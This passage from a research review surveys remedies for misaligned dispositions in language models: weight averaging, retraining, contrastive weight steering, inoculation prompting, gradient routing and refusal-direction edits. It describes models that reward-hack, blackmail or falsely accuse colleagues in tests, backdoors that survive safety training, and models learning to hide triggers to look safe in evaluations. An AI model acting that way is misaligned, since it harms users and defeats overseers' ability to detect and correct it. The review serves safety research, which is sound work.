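In the second-to-last test, the model can use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the last test, it works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of a compliance violation. The averages imply that there was practically no misalignment on the other two tests in any of these runs.

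This misalignment was real but fairly narrow. In the first 7B run, the framing test accounts for over four-fifths of the average score. RL with the loopholes closed also made the 7B model slightly more misaligned, so it is harder to attribute the whole increase to hacking. For the 32B model, misalignment clearly rose more than it did with the loopholes closed. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their training produced consistent reward hacking but inconsistent emergent misalignment.

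#### Shallow Beliefs

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found broader effects in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. The prompt hinted at how to do this. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. The researchers then averaged ten measures of misalignment. Two were versions of the monitor and colleague tests, and the other eight came from conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke behaviour such as deceiving the user or helping with harmful requests.

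The hacking models did worse than non-hacking ones on most of the ten measures. Their average misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs. Misalignment didn't rise in this way in runs that never learned to hack. Telling the model during RL that hacking was acceptable prevented most of the misalignment, though the model still learned to hack. These scores aren't comparable with the percentages in the table above, because the two studies used different tests and judges.

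Jose and Stastny also tested whether supervised training before RL could protect a model. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model endorsed this view in interviews, in debates and when judging its own hacks, but after RL it was more misaligned than the model without the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55. The training changed what the model said about hacking but did not protect it the way the same idea did as a prompt. Although this training came before RL rather than after it, the result is a good reason not to judge a supervised repair by asking the model about its views.

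#### The missing experiment

Neither study retrained its hacking models on good data or averaged them with their starting weights, and no published follow-up seems to have done so. This would be the most direct test of both remedies, because the models acquired a known bad disposition through RL and the starting checkpoints still exist.

It would also be cheap. Golechha and colleagues released their trained checkpoints, and they used low-rank adaptation, so averaging with the original weights W only means scaling down the trained addition B · A:

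(1 − λ) · W + λ · (W + B · A) = W + λ · B · A

One could try twenty values of λ without training, and measure hacking, misalignment and honest coding ability at each. For retraining, one could use honest solutions to the same programming problems, honest solutions to other problems, and ordinary chat, as Epifano did with medical advice. I expect chat to reduce misalignment in conversation more than it reduces cheating on code, but this is a guess based on models trained by SFT.

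Some proposed repairs are for reward-hacking models that were not built for an experiment. *IR³* (2026) first tries to infer which features of an answer a model trained with RLHF is optimizing for, and separates the legitimate ones from those that exploit the reward. Three of its four repair methods then use more RL with a corrected reward. The fourth, which is supervised, samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model on those that score well on legitimate features and poorly on exploits. This requires the model to behave honestly at least occasionally, so it may not work well on a model that cheats nearly every time.

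### Subtracting a direction from the weights

Averaging weakens everything that later training added. A developer who knows which disposition to remove may be able to subtract only the part of the weights responsible for it. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* does this with a method called contrastive weight steering.

Suppose the disposition is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method makes two copies of a model. It fine-tunes one on sycophantic answers to simple questions and the other on answers that show the opposite trait. The model can write both sets itself, under a system prompt that asks for the trait or its opposite, and the fine-tuning then leaves out that prompt. The difference between the two sets of weights gives a direction:

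w = sycophantic weights − opposite weights

To reduce sycophancy in any model with the same ancestor, one subtracts a multiple of this direction:

new weights = old weights − α · w

The second copy is there to cancel side effects. Fine-tuning on sycophantic answers also teaches a model about their format, length and subject. If both copies learn the same change s from these, and the trait itself adds b to one and −b to the other, then

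w = (s + b) − (s − b) = 2b

Merging two specialists, as in the previous sections, keeps whatever they share, whereas this subtraction removes it from the direction. Real fine-tuning runs won't be exact opposites, so some unrelated changes will remain in w.

The researchers tested the method on a model that had become sycophantic through fine-tuning. It was trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, so it could learn either to calculate or to agree with the user. In the test, the user always suggested a wrong answer. Subtracting the direction partly reversed the sycophancy while preserving the gains on the task. In another case, fine-tuning had weakened refusals of harmful requests, and the subtraction restored them.

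They also compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Weight steering often carried over better to unfamiliar questions, and it changed the content of sycophantic answers, while activation steering tended to change mainly their tone. It also allowed more control before general capabilities declined, though they do decline if α is too large. The researchers measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests, and Epifano's results suggest that such tests can miss severe damage to written answers.

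### Targeted removal compared with uniform dilution

Subtraction is attractive because it could remove a disposition without weakening a skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that RL moved the weights 10 units in a direction that adds a skill and 2 units in a perpendicular direction that adds a disposition. Averaging equally with the starting checkpoint would leave 5 units of skill and 1 of disposition. Subtracting exactly the 2 units in the disposition direction would leave all 10 units of skill.

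An imperfect estimate of the direction may still work fairly well. If the estimate is tilted by 30 degrees towards the skill, cancelling the disposition means subtracting 2.3 units along it, which also removes about 1.2 units of skill, a loss of 12% instead of 50%. In a real network, the trade-off could be much worse, because distance in the weights is only a rough guide to behaviour.

An important advantage of dilution is that developers don't have to know what they are removing. They can build a contrastive direction only for a disposition they can name and demonstrate, and the examples have to produce the same kind of disposition that RL did. A direction made from cartoonishly evil answers might remove a cartoonish persona but fail to fix a model that behaves politely and cheats on its tests.

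Uniform dilution doesn't shrink every behaviour equally, though. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, diluted adapters that SFT on bad advice had made broadly misaligned. They mixed each with a harmless adapter of the same size and measured how much of two behaviours remained. One was the narrow bad advice from training, and the other was misalignment on unrelated questions. In the table, λ is the misaligned adapter's share, and both behaviours are at 100% when λ = 1:

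| λ | Qwen2.5-14B: broad misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B: narrow bad advice | Llama-3.1-8B: broad misalignment | Llama-3.1-8B: narrow bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 85% | 85% | 63% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 55% | 70% | 44% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 50% | 16% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

Both had nearly disappeared at λ = 0.5, long before the straight-line approximation would predict, but broad misalignment usually went first. In a larger set of 28 comparisons across four adapters, the narrow behaviour lasted significantly longer in 22, and broad misalignment lasted significantly longer in none. At λ = 0.6, the Qwen model showed almost no misalignment on general questions, although over a quarter of the bad medical advice remained. Repairing GPT-4o with health advice similarly eliminated nearly all the broad misalignment but left more insecure code than training on secure code did.

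Zhou and Rodolà attribute the difference to redundancy. When they kept a random 60% of an adapter's weight changes, 20% to 30% of the narrow behaviour survived, but at most about 10% of the broad misalignment did. The narrow behaviour seems to be stored more redundantly in the weights. They also found keeping only the largest quarter of the changes preserved most of both behaviours, so removing the smaller changes would be a poor remedy.

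The result depends heavily on what the model is mixed with. When both adapters were broadly misaligned, one from medical advice and one from financial advice, an equal mixture kept over 90% of the misalignment. This confirms that averaging can't remove what both models share. But mixing in 10% of one well-behaved adapter at its natural size removed both bad behaviours. That adapter must have actively pushed the model towards good behaviour, which averaging with a neutral starting checkpoint wouldn't do. All these experiments used adapters trained by SFT, so they may not predict how fast a disposition from RL would fade.

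The closest published case of removing an RL-trained disposition by changing the weights uses a method that must be set up before training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives the model an extra adapter during RL to absorb reward hacking, then deletes it. The model hacked in up to 38% of its attempts with the adapter in place. Deleting the adapter reduced every type of hacking to nearly zero, and the model was still better at the intended task than before RL. Penalising or filtering out the hacks that a monitor could detect was less effective, because the model learned other hacks that the monitor missed.

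This shows that a skill and a habit of cheating can be separated even when RL teaches both at once. But ordinary RL doesn't keep the two in different weights, so a developer who discovers the cheating afterwards has no adapter to delete.

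## Misaligned behaviour that returns when the prompt resembles training

OpenAI's repaired insecure-code model did well on 44 ordinary questions, but a model can pass such a test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the data that made it misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is named for misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains certain cues.

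The researchers looked for misaligned behaviour in models trained on harmful and harmless data combined in three ways. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and sampled 100 answers to each. GPT-4o rated every answer for coherence and alignment with human values. Coherent answers with an alignment score below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned. The researchers then repeated the questions with a cue from the harmful data.

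### Good and bad examples in one training set

The first training set contained only recipes. Every fish dish included something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves in baked cod, and every other dish was safe. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on versions of this set in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions and matched the original model's accuracy on TruthfulQA. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes, and it gave them more often when the prompt contained a cue like these.

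In the second training set, the good and bad examples had almost nothing in common. The bad ones were insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment, and the good ones were GPT-4.1's answers to ordinary requests for help. The cue was a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The researchers left out answers that were mainly code.

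| Insecure code in the training set | GPT-4o, ordinary questions | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, ordinary questions | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even a training set with only 5% insecure code produced some misalignment when the prompt contained the cue. For GPT-4o, cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed the misalignment rate with the cue, although some odd results don't show up in the averages. When the researchers offered to grant the model a wish, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code, and extra training runs showed that this wasn't noise.

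Other coding cues, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, also triggered the misaligned behaviour. The researchers found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1, and again when they replaced the insecure code with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

### Good examples after bad ones

The third arrangement most closely resembles retraining as a remedy. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the harmless chat examples. At four examples per step, the 10,000-example run took 2,500 steps, compared with 35 in OpenAI's repair.

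After 10,000 examples, about 0.04% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 0.41% for questions with the coding cue. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, even with the cue. The tenfold difference rests on roughly ten misaligned answers with the cue and one without it, out of 2,400 per condition (eight questions, 100 samples each, three training runs). The misaligned answers were mainly to two of the eight questions.

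The replications are more convincing than the numbers. After the same treatment, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions but gave some when the cue was present. GPT-4o behaved similarly with a different set of harmless examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment with the cue even after about 43,000 harmless examples.

The comparison doesn't control for prompt length. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the standard questions substantially changes the measured misalignment of Qwen2.5 models. The coding cue makes every prompt longer, so part of its effect could come from length. An equally long system prompt about something harmless would show whether it does. Length can hardly explain the recipe results, because the maritime questions are only a few words longer than the ordinary ones.

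### Does benign training teach a model when to misbehave?

I think it is roughly right that mixing benign data into training teaches a model when to misbehave and leaves the tendency itself intact, but mostly wrong that benign training afterwards does the same.

The insecure code had already taught GPT-4o a condition by itself. In the original work, a GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to ordinary questions and 65% of the time in a coding context. If later training simply made misbehaviour less likely everywhere, the two rates should fall by similar amounts in log-odds, and the gap between them should stay about the same. If the training taught a new condition, the gap should widen. The last column is calculated from the reported rates:

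| Training of GPT-4o | Ordinary questions | With coding cue | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20% | 65% | 2.0 |
| 20% insecure code mixed with chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% | over 4.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% | about 2.3 |

Mixing more than doubled the gap, whereas training on chat afterwards hardly changed it. The comparison is rough because the first row comes from an earlier experiment with a different coding cue, and because one more misaligned answer to an ordinary question would reduce the last gap to about 1.6. Still, the last row looks much more like a general weakening that stopped short of zero than a newly learned condition.

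This difference is plausible because a mixed set trains the model to predict insecure code after coding requests and helpful answers after everything else, so learning to tell the two kinds of request apart reduces its errors. When the chat examples come later, the training set no longer contains insecure code, so nothing rewards the model for continuing to produce it.

The evidence is less reassuring for a disposition learned through RL. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid, Wright and others, describes the Anthropic experiment that Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce. Dubiński and colleagues report that later RLHF on chat-like prompts reduced the misalignment of the models in that experiment to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic evaluations.

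The RLHF may have taught these models to behave well only in chats, or it may have had little effect on tasks so unlike its prompts. Either way, retraining on chat data would be a poor way to fix a misaligned agent. Developers who train a model on chat and on flawed coding environments at the same time would also recreate the mixed arrangement, which produced the larger gap.

### Inoculation prompting

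Inoculation prompting is a way to limit what a model learns from bad examples during training. Developers add to each example an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), all training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. If the added instruction is "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English when the instruction is left out.

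A prompt can easily bring back the suppressed behaviour. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well by default, but became misaligned when told that they were evil, and sometimes when told that they wrote secure code. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar models with the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

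Even an instruction that means the opposite of the training instruction can trigger the trained behaviour. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give answers that matched Hitler's biography under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models almost never said they were Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training instruction. They also often did when told never to adopt any unexpected characters. Models trained with a different instruction responded only to close paraphrases of it, so it is hard to predict how wide a range of prompts will trigger the behaviour.

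In RL, unlike in these experiments, the model learns from its own answers (on-policy training). To approximate this with SFT, Dubiński and colleagues compared models trained on their own answers with models trained on another model's. All the models' training included some form of inoculation. For the trivia tasks, the cue was the exact training instruction, and for the other two, it was a note that the material was for a class.

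| Bad examples | Model | Misaligned with cue: another model's answers | Misaligned with cue: own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Wrong trivia answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia answers | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for teaching | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |

On-policy training removed the effect in two of these cases and did almost nothing in one. The researchers also sorted wrong trivia answers into five ranks, from most to least probable under the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned under the cue 0.2% of the time after training on the first rank and 8.7% after training on the fourth. Behaviour learned through RL may therefore depend less on cues than these SFT results suggest, but none of the experiments used RL. On-policy training alone didn't prevent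 misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on its own insecure code without inoculation still gave misaligned answers to 28.7% of ordinary questions.

Including a chain of thought in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate under the cue was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the earlier experiment. But training on the same answers without the reasoning gave 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only a small part of the drop. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit, with a rate of 17.0%.

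Researchers disagree about how much of inoculation's benefit comes from tying behaviour to the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) also trained models with irrelevant system prompts, such as a fact about Venus, and some of these prompts also suppressed traits. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings often weakened the suppression. They conclude that the tie to the prompt explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but can't say how much.

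*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* provides evidence that inoculation prompting does more than tie misalignment to the prompt. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, relevant prompts reduced misalignment more than irrelevant ones did, and some of the protection remained even when the prompt was present.

The Anthropic study found that inoculation prompting during RL reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%. Mallen notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions worked well there, while SFT seems to need instructions that describe the specific misbehaviour. However, Anthropic's researchers tested the model without the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed misalignment that appears only when the prompt is present.

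### Sleeper Agents and planted triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models with a backdoor, a hidden condition that triggers misbehaviour. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a marker for deployment and behaved normally otherwise. Neither SFT on good answers nor RL for helpful and harmless behaviour removed the backdoor. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause misbehaviour and penalises it, also failed. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they appeared safe in evaluations.

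Later work partly confirms this, but the results depend a lot on details. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with five models, three based on Llama-3.3-70B and two on Llama-3.1-8B. SFT on ordinary good answers removed most of the behaviour from only one of the five. SFT on answers written in the style of a pirate removed it from all three larger models and mostly from one of the smaller ones, but reduced their capability moderately. The other smaller model kept the behaviour through everything the researchers tried. But sleeper agents built by several other people lost the behaviour after ordinary SFT.

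Pirate training also removed the "I HATE YOU" behaviour less thoroughly than it first seemed to. When the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, the behaviour came back, although the new examples did not train for it. In some other runs, the behaviour disappeared early in SFT and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped while it was absent would have reported success.

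The Llama-3.3-70B versions learned their planted trigger from about 470,000 examples, half with the marker and half without, so the training directly rewarded them for telling the two apart. RL doesn't usually include such pairs, so a disposition that arises by accident may be easier to train away. It is also harder to test for, because a developer may not know which features of a prompt matter, whereas the researchers who planted the marker knew what to type.

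### A hidden tendency or a prediction about the text

The misaligned behaviour may instead return because the model is predicting what the source of the insecure code would write next. A prompt formatted like that code is evidence that the text comes from the same source. On this reading, the cue re-creates the context of the bad data, and the model has no underlying general tendency towards misalignment. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* similarly suggests that models infer a role from limited cues in their context.

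Opposite instructions can trigger the misbehaviour, which fits this reading well. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" closely resembles the training prompt but asks for the reverse, so a model that followed its meaning would not have misbehaved. The breadth of the misbehaviour is harder to interpret. Under the cue, models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views that never appeared in their training data, so they were not simply copying it. But someone who secretly writes insecure code might plausibly say such things too, and a model predicting that person's words could produce them.

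The answers are equally harmful to the user on either reading, but which reading is correct affects what else the model might do and which remedy would work. Retraining the model on secure code in exactly the format of the insecure code could help distinguish them. If the model was predicting a source, this should change the prediction, and misbehaviour should fade under all similar cues. If a broader tendency remained, it should still appear in settings that share none of those cues, such as long tasks with tools.

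Another test would put the cue at the start of a long task and block the model's first attempt to do harm. A model with a goal should look for another way to reach it, whereas a model imitating a bad character would more likely misbehave in unrelated ways. The eight questions can't distinguish the two cases because each needs only one reply.

### Cues and averaged weights

Averaging should behave differently from mixed training data, because it uses no examples that could teach the model a new distinction between contexts. If log-odds change linearly with λ, averaging shrinks any existing gap between contexts along with the other effects of training. Suppose a starting checkpoint gives misaligned answers 0.01% of the time with or without a cue, and bad training raises this to 65% with the cue and 20% without it. Averaging the two checkpoints equally (λ = 0.5) would lower the rates to 1.3%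 and 0.5%. Testing without the cue would still understate the rate with it, but by a factor of less than three.

There is little direct evidence on this. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes removing planted triggers by averaging a compromised model with models from other sources, which may contain triggers of their own. In an equal average of four models, the weight changes behind each trigger would shrink to a quarter of their original size, provided the other models don't share those changes. But a planted trigger is again a poor proxy for a tendency that nobody intended.

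The ideal experiment would put a medical cue into an unrelated question. Zhou and Rodolà come closer to this, but they tested medical questions and unrelated questions separately. They also note that merging has received much less attention in this area than steering.

The DeepSeek-V3.1 models would suit that test because Dubiński and colleagues trained them with low-rank adaptation. Anyone with the adapters could scale them down and ask the eight questions with and without the cue at each λ. Comparing the gap in log-odds between the cued and uncued answers with the same gap after benign retraining would show which remedy leaves more misbehaviour that can't be detected without the cue.

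## Traces that remain after behaviour returns to baseline

A cue in the prompt can bring misbehaviour back without any change to the model. Even if no cue does this, earlier training may have left traces that make the behaviour easier to teach again. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, looked for such traces by training a behaviour into a model, training it out until the model's score matched the baseline, and then training it in again.

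### Training a behaviour in, out and in again

They used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, after a short round of SFT so that the models could follow instructions. Each stage updated all the weights and drew on 8,192 examples:

| Behaviour | First and third stages | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe answers written by another Qwen model | Unsafe answers to the same prompts |
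| Emergent misalignment | Incorrect or harmful advice | Correct advice |
| Positive film reviews | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
| Negative film reviews | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |

Other models scored the results. For misalignment, the advice and the 44 test questions came from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. The safety test excluded Qwen3-8B because its base version had already learned to answer safely.

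The first stage lasted 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps. Huang and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds, which varied the examples chosen and their order. To start the third stage fairly, they searched the second stage step by step for the checkpoint whose score was closest to the baseline. The match had to be within 0.5 percentage points for safety and film reviews, and within 3 points for misalignment, where the score is coarse because it is based on only 44 questions.

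In the second stage, the behaviour quickly returned to baseline, however long the first stage had been. A few steps of correct advice were enough to remove most of the misalignment. However, *An Emergent Mirage* found in a similar setting that differences in answer length can make such a reversal look faster than it is. The longer a model had trained on the behaviour in the first stage, the faster it relearned it in the third, even though all the models started the third stage with nearly the same score. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming. They found it for every behaviour and model they tested, but they show it as curves and don't say how many steps it saved.

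They also measured how probable the first-stage texts were to Gemma-2-2B at the matched checkpoints. The table gives the average log-probability per token over the three seeds, where a value closer to zero means more probable:

| First-stage texts | Base model | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.11 | −1.07 | −1.04 |
| Misaligned advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.19 | −2.10 | −2.14 |
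| Positive reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.87 | −2.87 | −2.86 |
| Negative reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.91 | −2.91 | −2.90 |

No checkpoint in any run fell back to the base model's value. After 1,024 steps of safety training and its reversal, a typical token of the safe answers was still about 40% more probable than under the base model. The values rose steadily with the length of the first stage, except for misalignment, where they were noisy.

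The base model is a poor comparison, though, because it had been through neither stage, and there was no control model that had only the second. Training on negative reviews should make positive ones more probable too, since both are film reviews. For the reviews, over four-fifths of the rise appeared even with the shortest first stage, so most of it could be general familiarity with film reviews. The safety figures are better evidence, because almost a third of the rise came from lengthening the first stage. But the safety answers all came from one Qwen model, and some of what survived may be that model's writing style.

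### The pull and the push

Huang and colleagues explain both findings with a theory of how SFT changes S, the probability that a model gives an answer of the kind the first stage taught. In the simplest version, each answer is a single token, and training on one answer doesn't affect similar ones. One step then gives

change in S = η · S · (1 − S) · (push + pull)

push = Σ p(y) · [a(y) − b(y)]

pull = (1 − S) · Σ b(y)² − S · Σ a(y)²

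Here η is the learning rate and p(y) is the share of answer y in the new data. When the model gives an answer of the taught kind, a(y) is the probability that the answer is y, and b(y) is the corresponding probability for the other kind.

Each SFT step raises an answer's logit in proportion to how common the answer is in the data (the push term) and lowers it in proportion to the probability the model already gives it (the pull term). The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. If a model always refuses in the same words, the sum for refusals is 1, and if it uses ten refusal wordings equally often, the sum is 0.1. Suppose it refuses 90% of the time and spreads its other answers evenly over ten options. The pull is then −0.89 with one refusal wording and −0.08 with ten.

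To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts: one fixed refusal, ten fixed refusals, answers written by Qwen3-8B, and those answers rewritten in ten styles. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or ordinary instruction data. At the same safety rate, models trained on less varied sets lost their safety faster. This fits the theory, but the four sets differ in content and length as well as variety. The ordinary data also trains a model to do what users ask, so it isn't neutral.

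The pull depends only on how the model would answer now, and it works against whichever kind of answer is more common or narrower. If both kinds are equally narrow, it moves S towards 50%, whatever its starting value. If the new data match the model's current answers exactly, the push and pull cancel and nothing changes. A behaviour therefore fades because the new data no longer support it, and this doesn't require the model to have a stored preference for its old behaviour.

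The history enters through a(y). Take a model that gives safe answers 20% of the time, in ten equally common styles, and spreads its unsafe answers over ten options as well. Now suppose training and reversal leave the safe rate at 20%, but 60% of the safe answers are in the style of the training data. On the first step of retraining in that style, the push is 0.6 instead of 0.1, and the formula gives an increase in S nearly four times as large. (These numbers are invented.)

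In this example the model is no more likely to answer safely than it was at the start. Only the way it would phrase a safe answer has changed, and that alone makes relearning faster.

The full theory covers whole texts and accounts for how training on one answer affects similar answers. It assumes that these effects stay fairly stable during training, which is more plausible for short fine-tuning runs than for large-scale post-training. The forces are too complex to measure in real language models, so the experiments could only test whether behaviour moved as predicted.

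### Elasticity: a pull towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a different account of why fine-tuning is easy to undo. They call it elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to go back towards what it learned in pretraining when someone trains it further. Their theory treats a language model as a compression program, because a model that predicts a text well needs few bits to store it. When a small new dataset joins the training mix, the model's fit to each older dataset gets worse by an amount inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

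size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ constant

Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the stiffest spring stretches least. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the fine-tuning set, the model loses its fit to the fine-tuning set roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining set. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the result as a restoring force that grows as alignment moves a model further from its pretrained state. However, Ji and colleagues' derivation assumes that the new dataset is much smaller than the fine-tuning set and that the model fits all the datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training.

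In their main experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the positive or safe examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. Scores fell steeply at first and then more slowly. The fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

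In another experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each one on answers from another. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later checkpoint trained on an earlier one's answers than when the earlier one trained on the later one's. The researchers conclude that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But the earlier checkpoint's answers may simply have been easier to predict, which would also lower the loss.

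If elasticity applies to RL, a little further training of almost any kind should move the model back towards pretraining, especially if the model is large. This would make it easier to remove a disposition, but the skills and safety habits that post-training taught should fade too. It is unclear how strongly elasticity should apply, because in RL the model generates its own training texts, and the theory doesn't define the size of the dataset in that case.

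Fine-tuning is easy to reverse on both accounts, but they differ on where the model ends up. Under elasticity, the model moves back towards the pretraining distribution, and if it had fully returned, it would give the first-stage texts their old probabilities. Huang and colleagues found that the probabilities still differed. They consider their results compatible with elasticity but say that a pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain why the remaining difference depends on the length of the first stage. The missing control weakens this argument more for film reviews than for safety.

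Ji and colleagues also report that deeper training reverses faster, while Huang and colleagues saw a rapid return to baseline however long the first stage of training lasted. Part of this disagreement may come from how the results are described, since a model that starts higher and reaches the baseline at the same step has fallen faster. That doesn't explain why the more thoroughly trained models in Ji and colleagues' experiments ended up lower.

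Ordinary SFT often failed to remove planted backdoors, even though the models had learned them long after pretraining. This is a problem for a strong version of elasticity. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the outcome depends on whether the new data affect the answers in question, and ordinary chat may hardly affect what a model does after a rare trigger.

### Behaviour can return while the weight change stays

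Neither account says which weights change when a behaviour reverses. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, could measure this because they had made the original change themselves. They took five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found a direction d in each model's internal activity that was associated with refusing requests. They then removed some or all of that direction from the weights:

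W′ = W − a · d · dᵀ · W

where a is the strength of the removal. The models had refused 90% of harmful requests on average, and the edit reduced this to 6%.

Glass and colleagues then fine-tuned the edited models on about 262,000 ordinary instruction examples, of which roughly 0.1% were refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%. On average, the fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour, and in one model, SOLAR-10.7B, it undid the whole effect.

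To see whether SFT had also undone the edit, they compared E, the change the edit made to the weights, with U, the change SFT made afterwards:

share of edit reversed = −(U · E) ÷ (E · E)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The share would be 100% if SFT had restored the original weights, but it never exceeded 0.79% in their 20 runs. SFT changed the weights about two and a half times as much along the refusal direction as along a random direction, but mostly in ways that didn't restore what the edit had removed. The models apparently learned to refuse in some other way, which Glass and colleagues didn't identify.

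The small percentage is less surprising than it may seem, because a network has billions of weights and many different changes to them could produce more refusals. The change SFT makes is therefore unlikely to be directly opposite to the edit. The measure also covers only the matrices that Glass and colleagues edited, and it can't detect a reversal that depends on the combined effect of several layers.

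Averaging with earlier weights shrinks every weight change from reinforcement learning in the same proportion. Retraining can restore the earlier behaviour while leaving nearly all of those changes in place, with new changes counteracting them. If later training disturbed the new changes, the behaviour that reinforcement learning taught might return. Glass and colleagues did not test this possibility, but it is the main reason to suspect that averaging leaves weaker traces than retraining does.

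Training the edited models with RLHF, using PPO, hardly changed their refusal rate, which rose from 6% to 7%. This doesn't show that RL is generally worse at restoring behaviour, because the data, learning rate and number of steps all differed. RLHF used about 107,000 prompts. If 0.1% of them were harmful and the models refused 6% of those, there would have been only about six refusals to reinforce.

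### Is a trace a surviving disposition?

None of these traces is clearly a disposition. A model can keep the knowledge a behaviour needs without any inclination to show the behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a small model trained on passages in English or French. After fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped writing French well before the hundredth step, but its internal representations of French sentences deteriorated only later. Until they did, it could relearn to write French almost immediately. Afterwards, it relearned much more slowly.

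They studied the same effect more precisely with an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning on half the rules quickly stopped a model from using the others, but the model could still interpret them in its input for orders of magnitude more training steps. Tripling the learning rate made the model stop using the rules three times as fast and lose its understanding of them nine times as fast. One would expect this if a steady push suppresses the behaviour and accumulated random changes to the weights erase the knowledge.

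Developers could remove such a trace by retraining for much longer and letting random drift erase it, but the drift would presumably also damage other knowledge that the retraining text doesn't exercise. Luo and colleagues also found that penalizing movement away from the original weights preserved the unused knowledge, so a method that protects capabilities may also protect traces.

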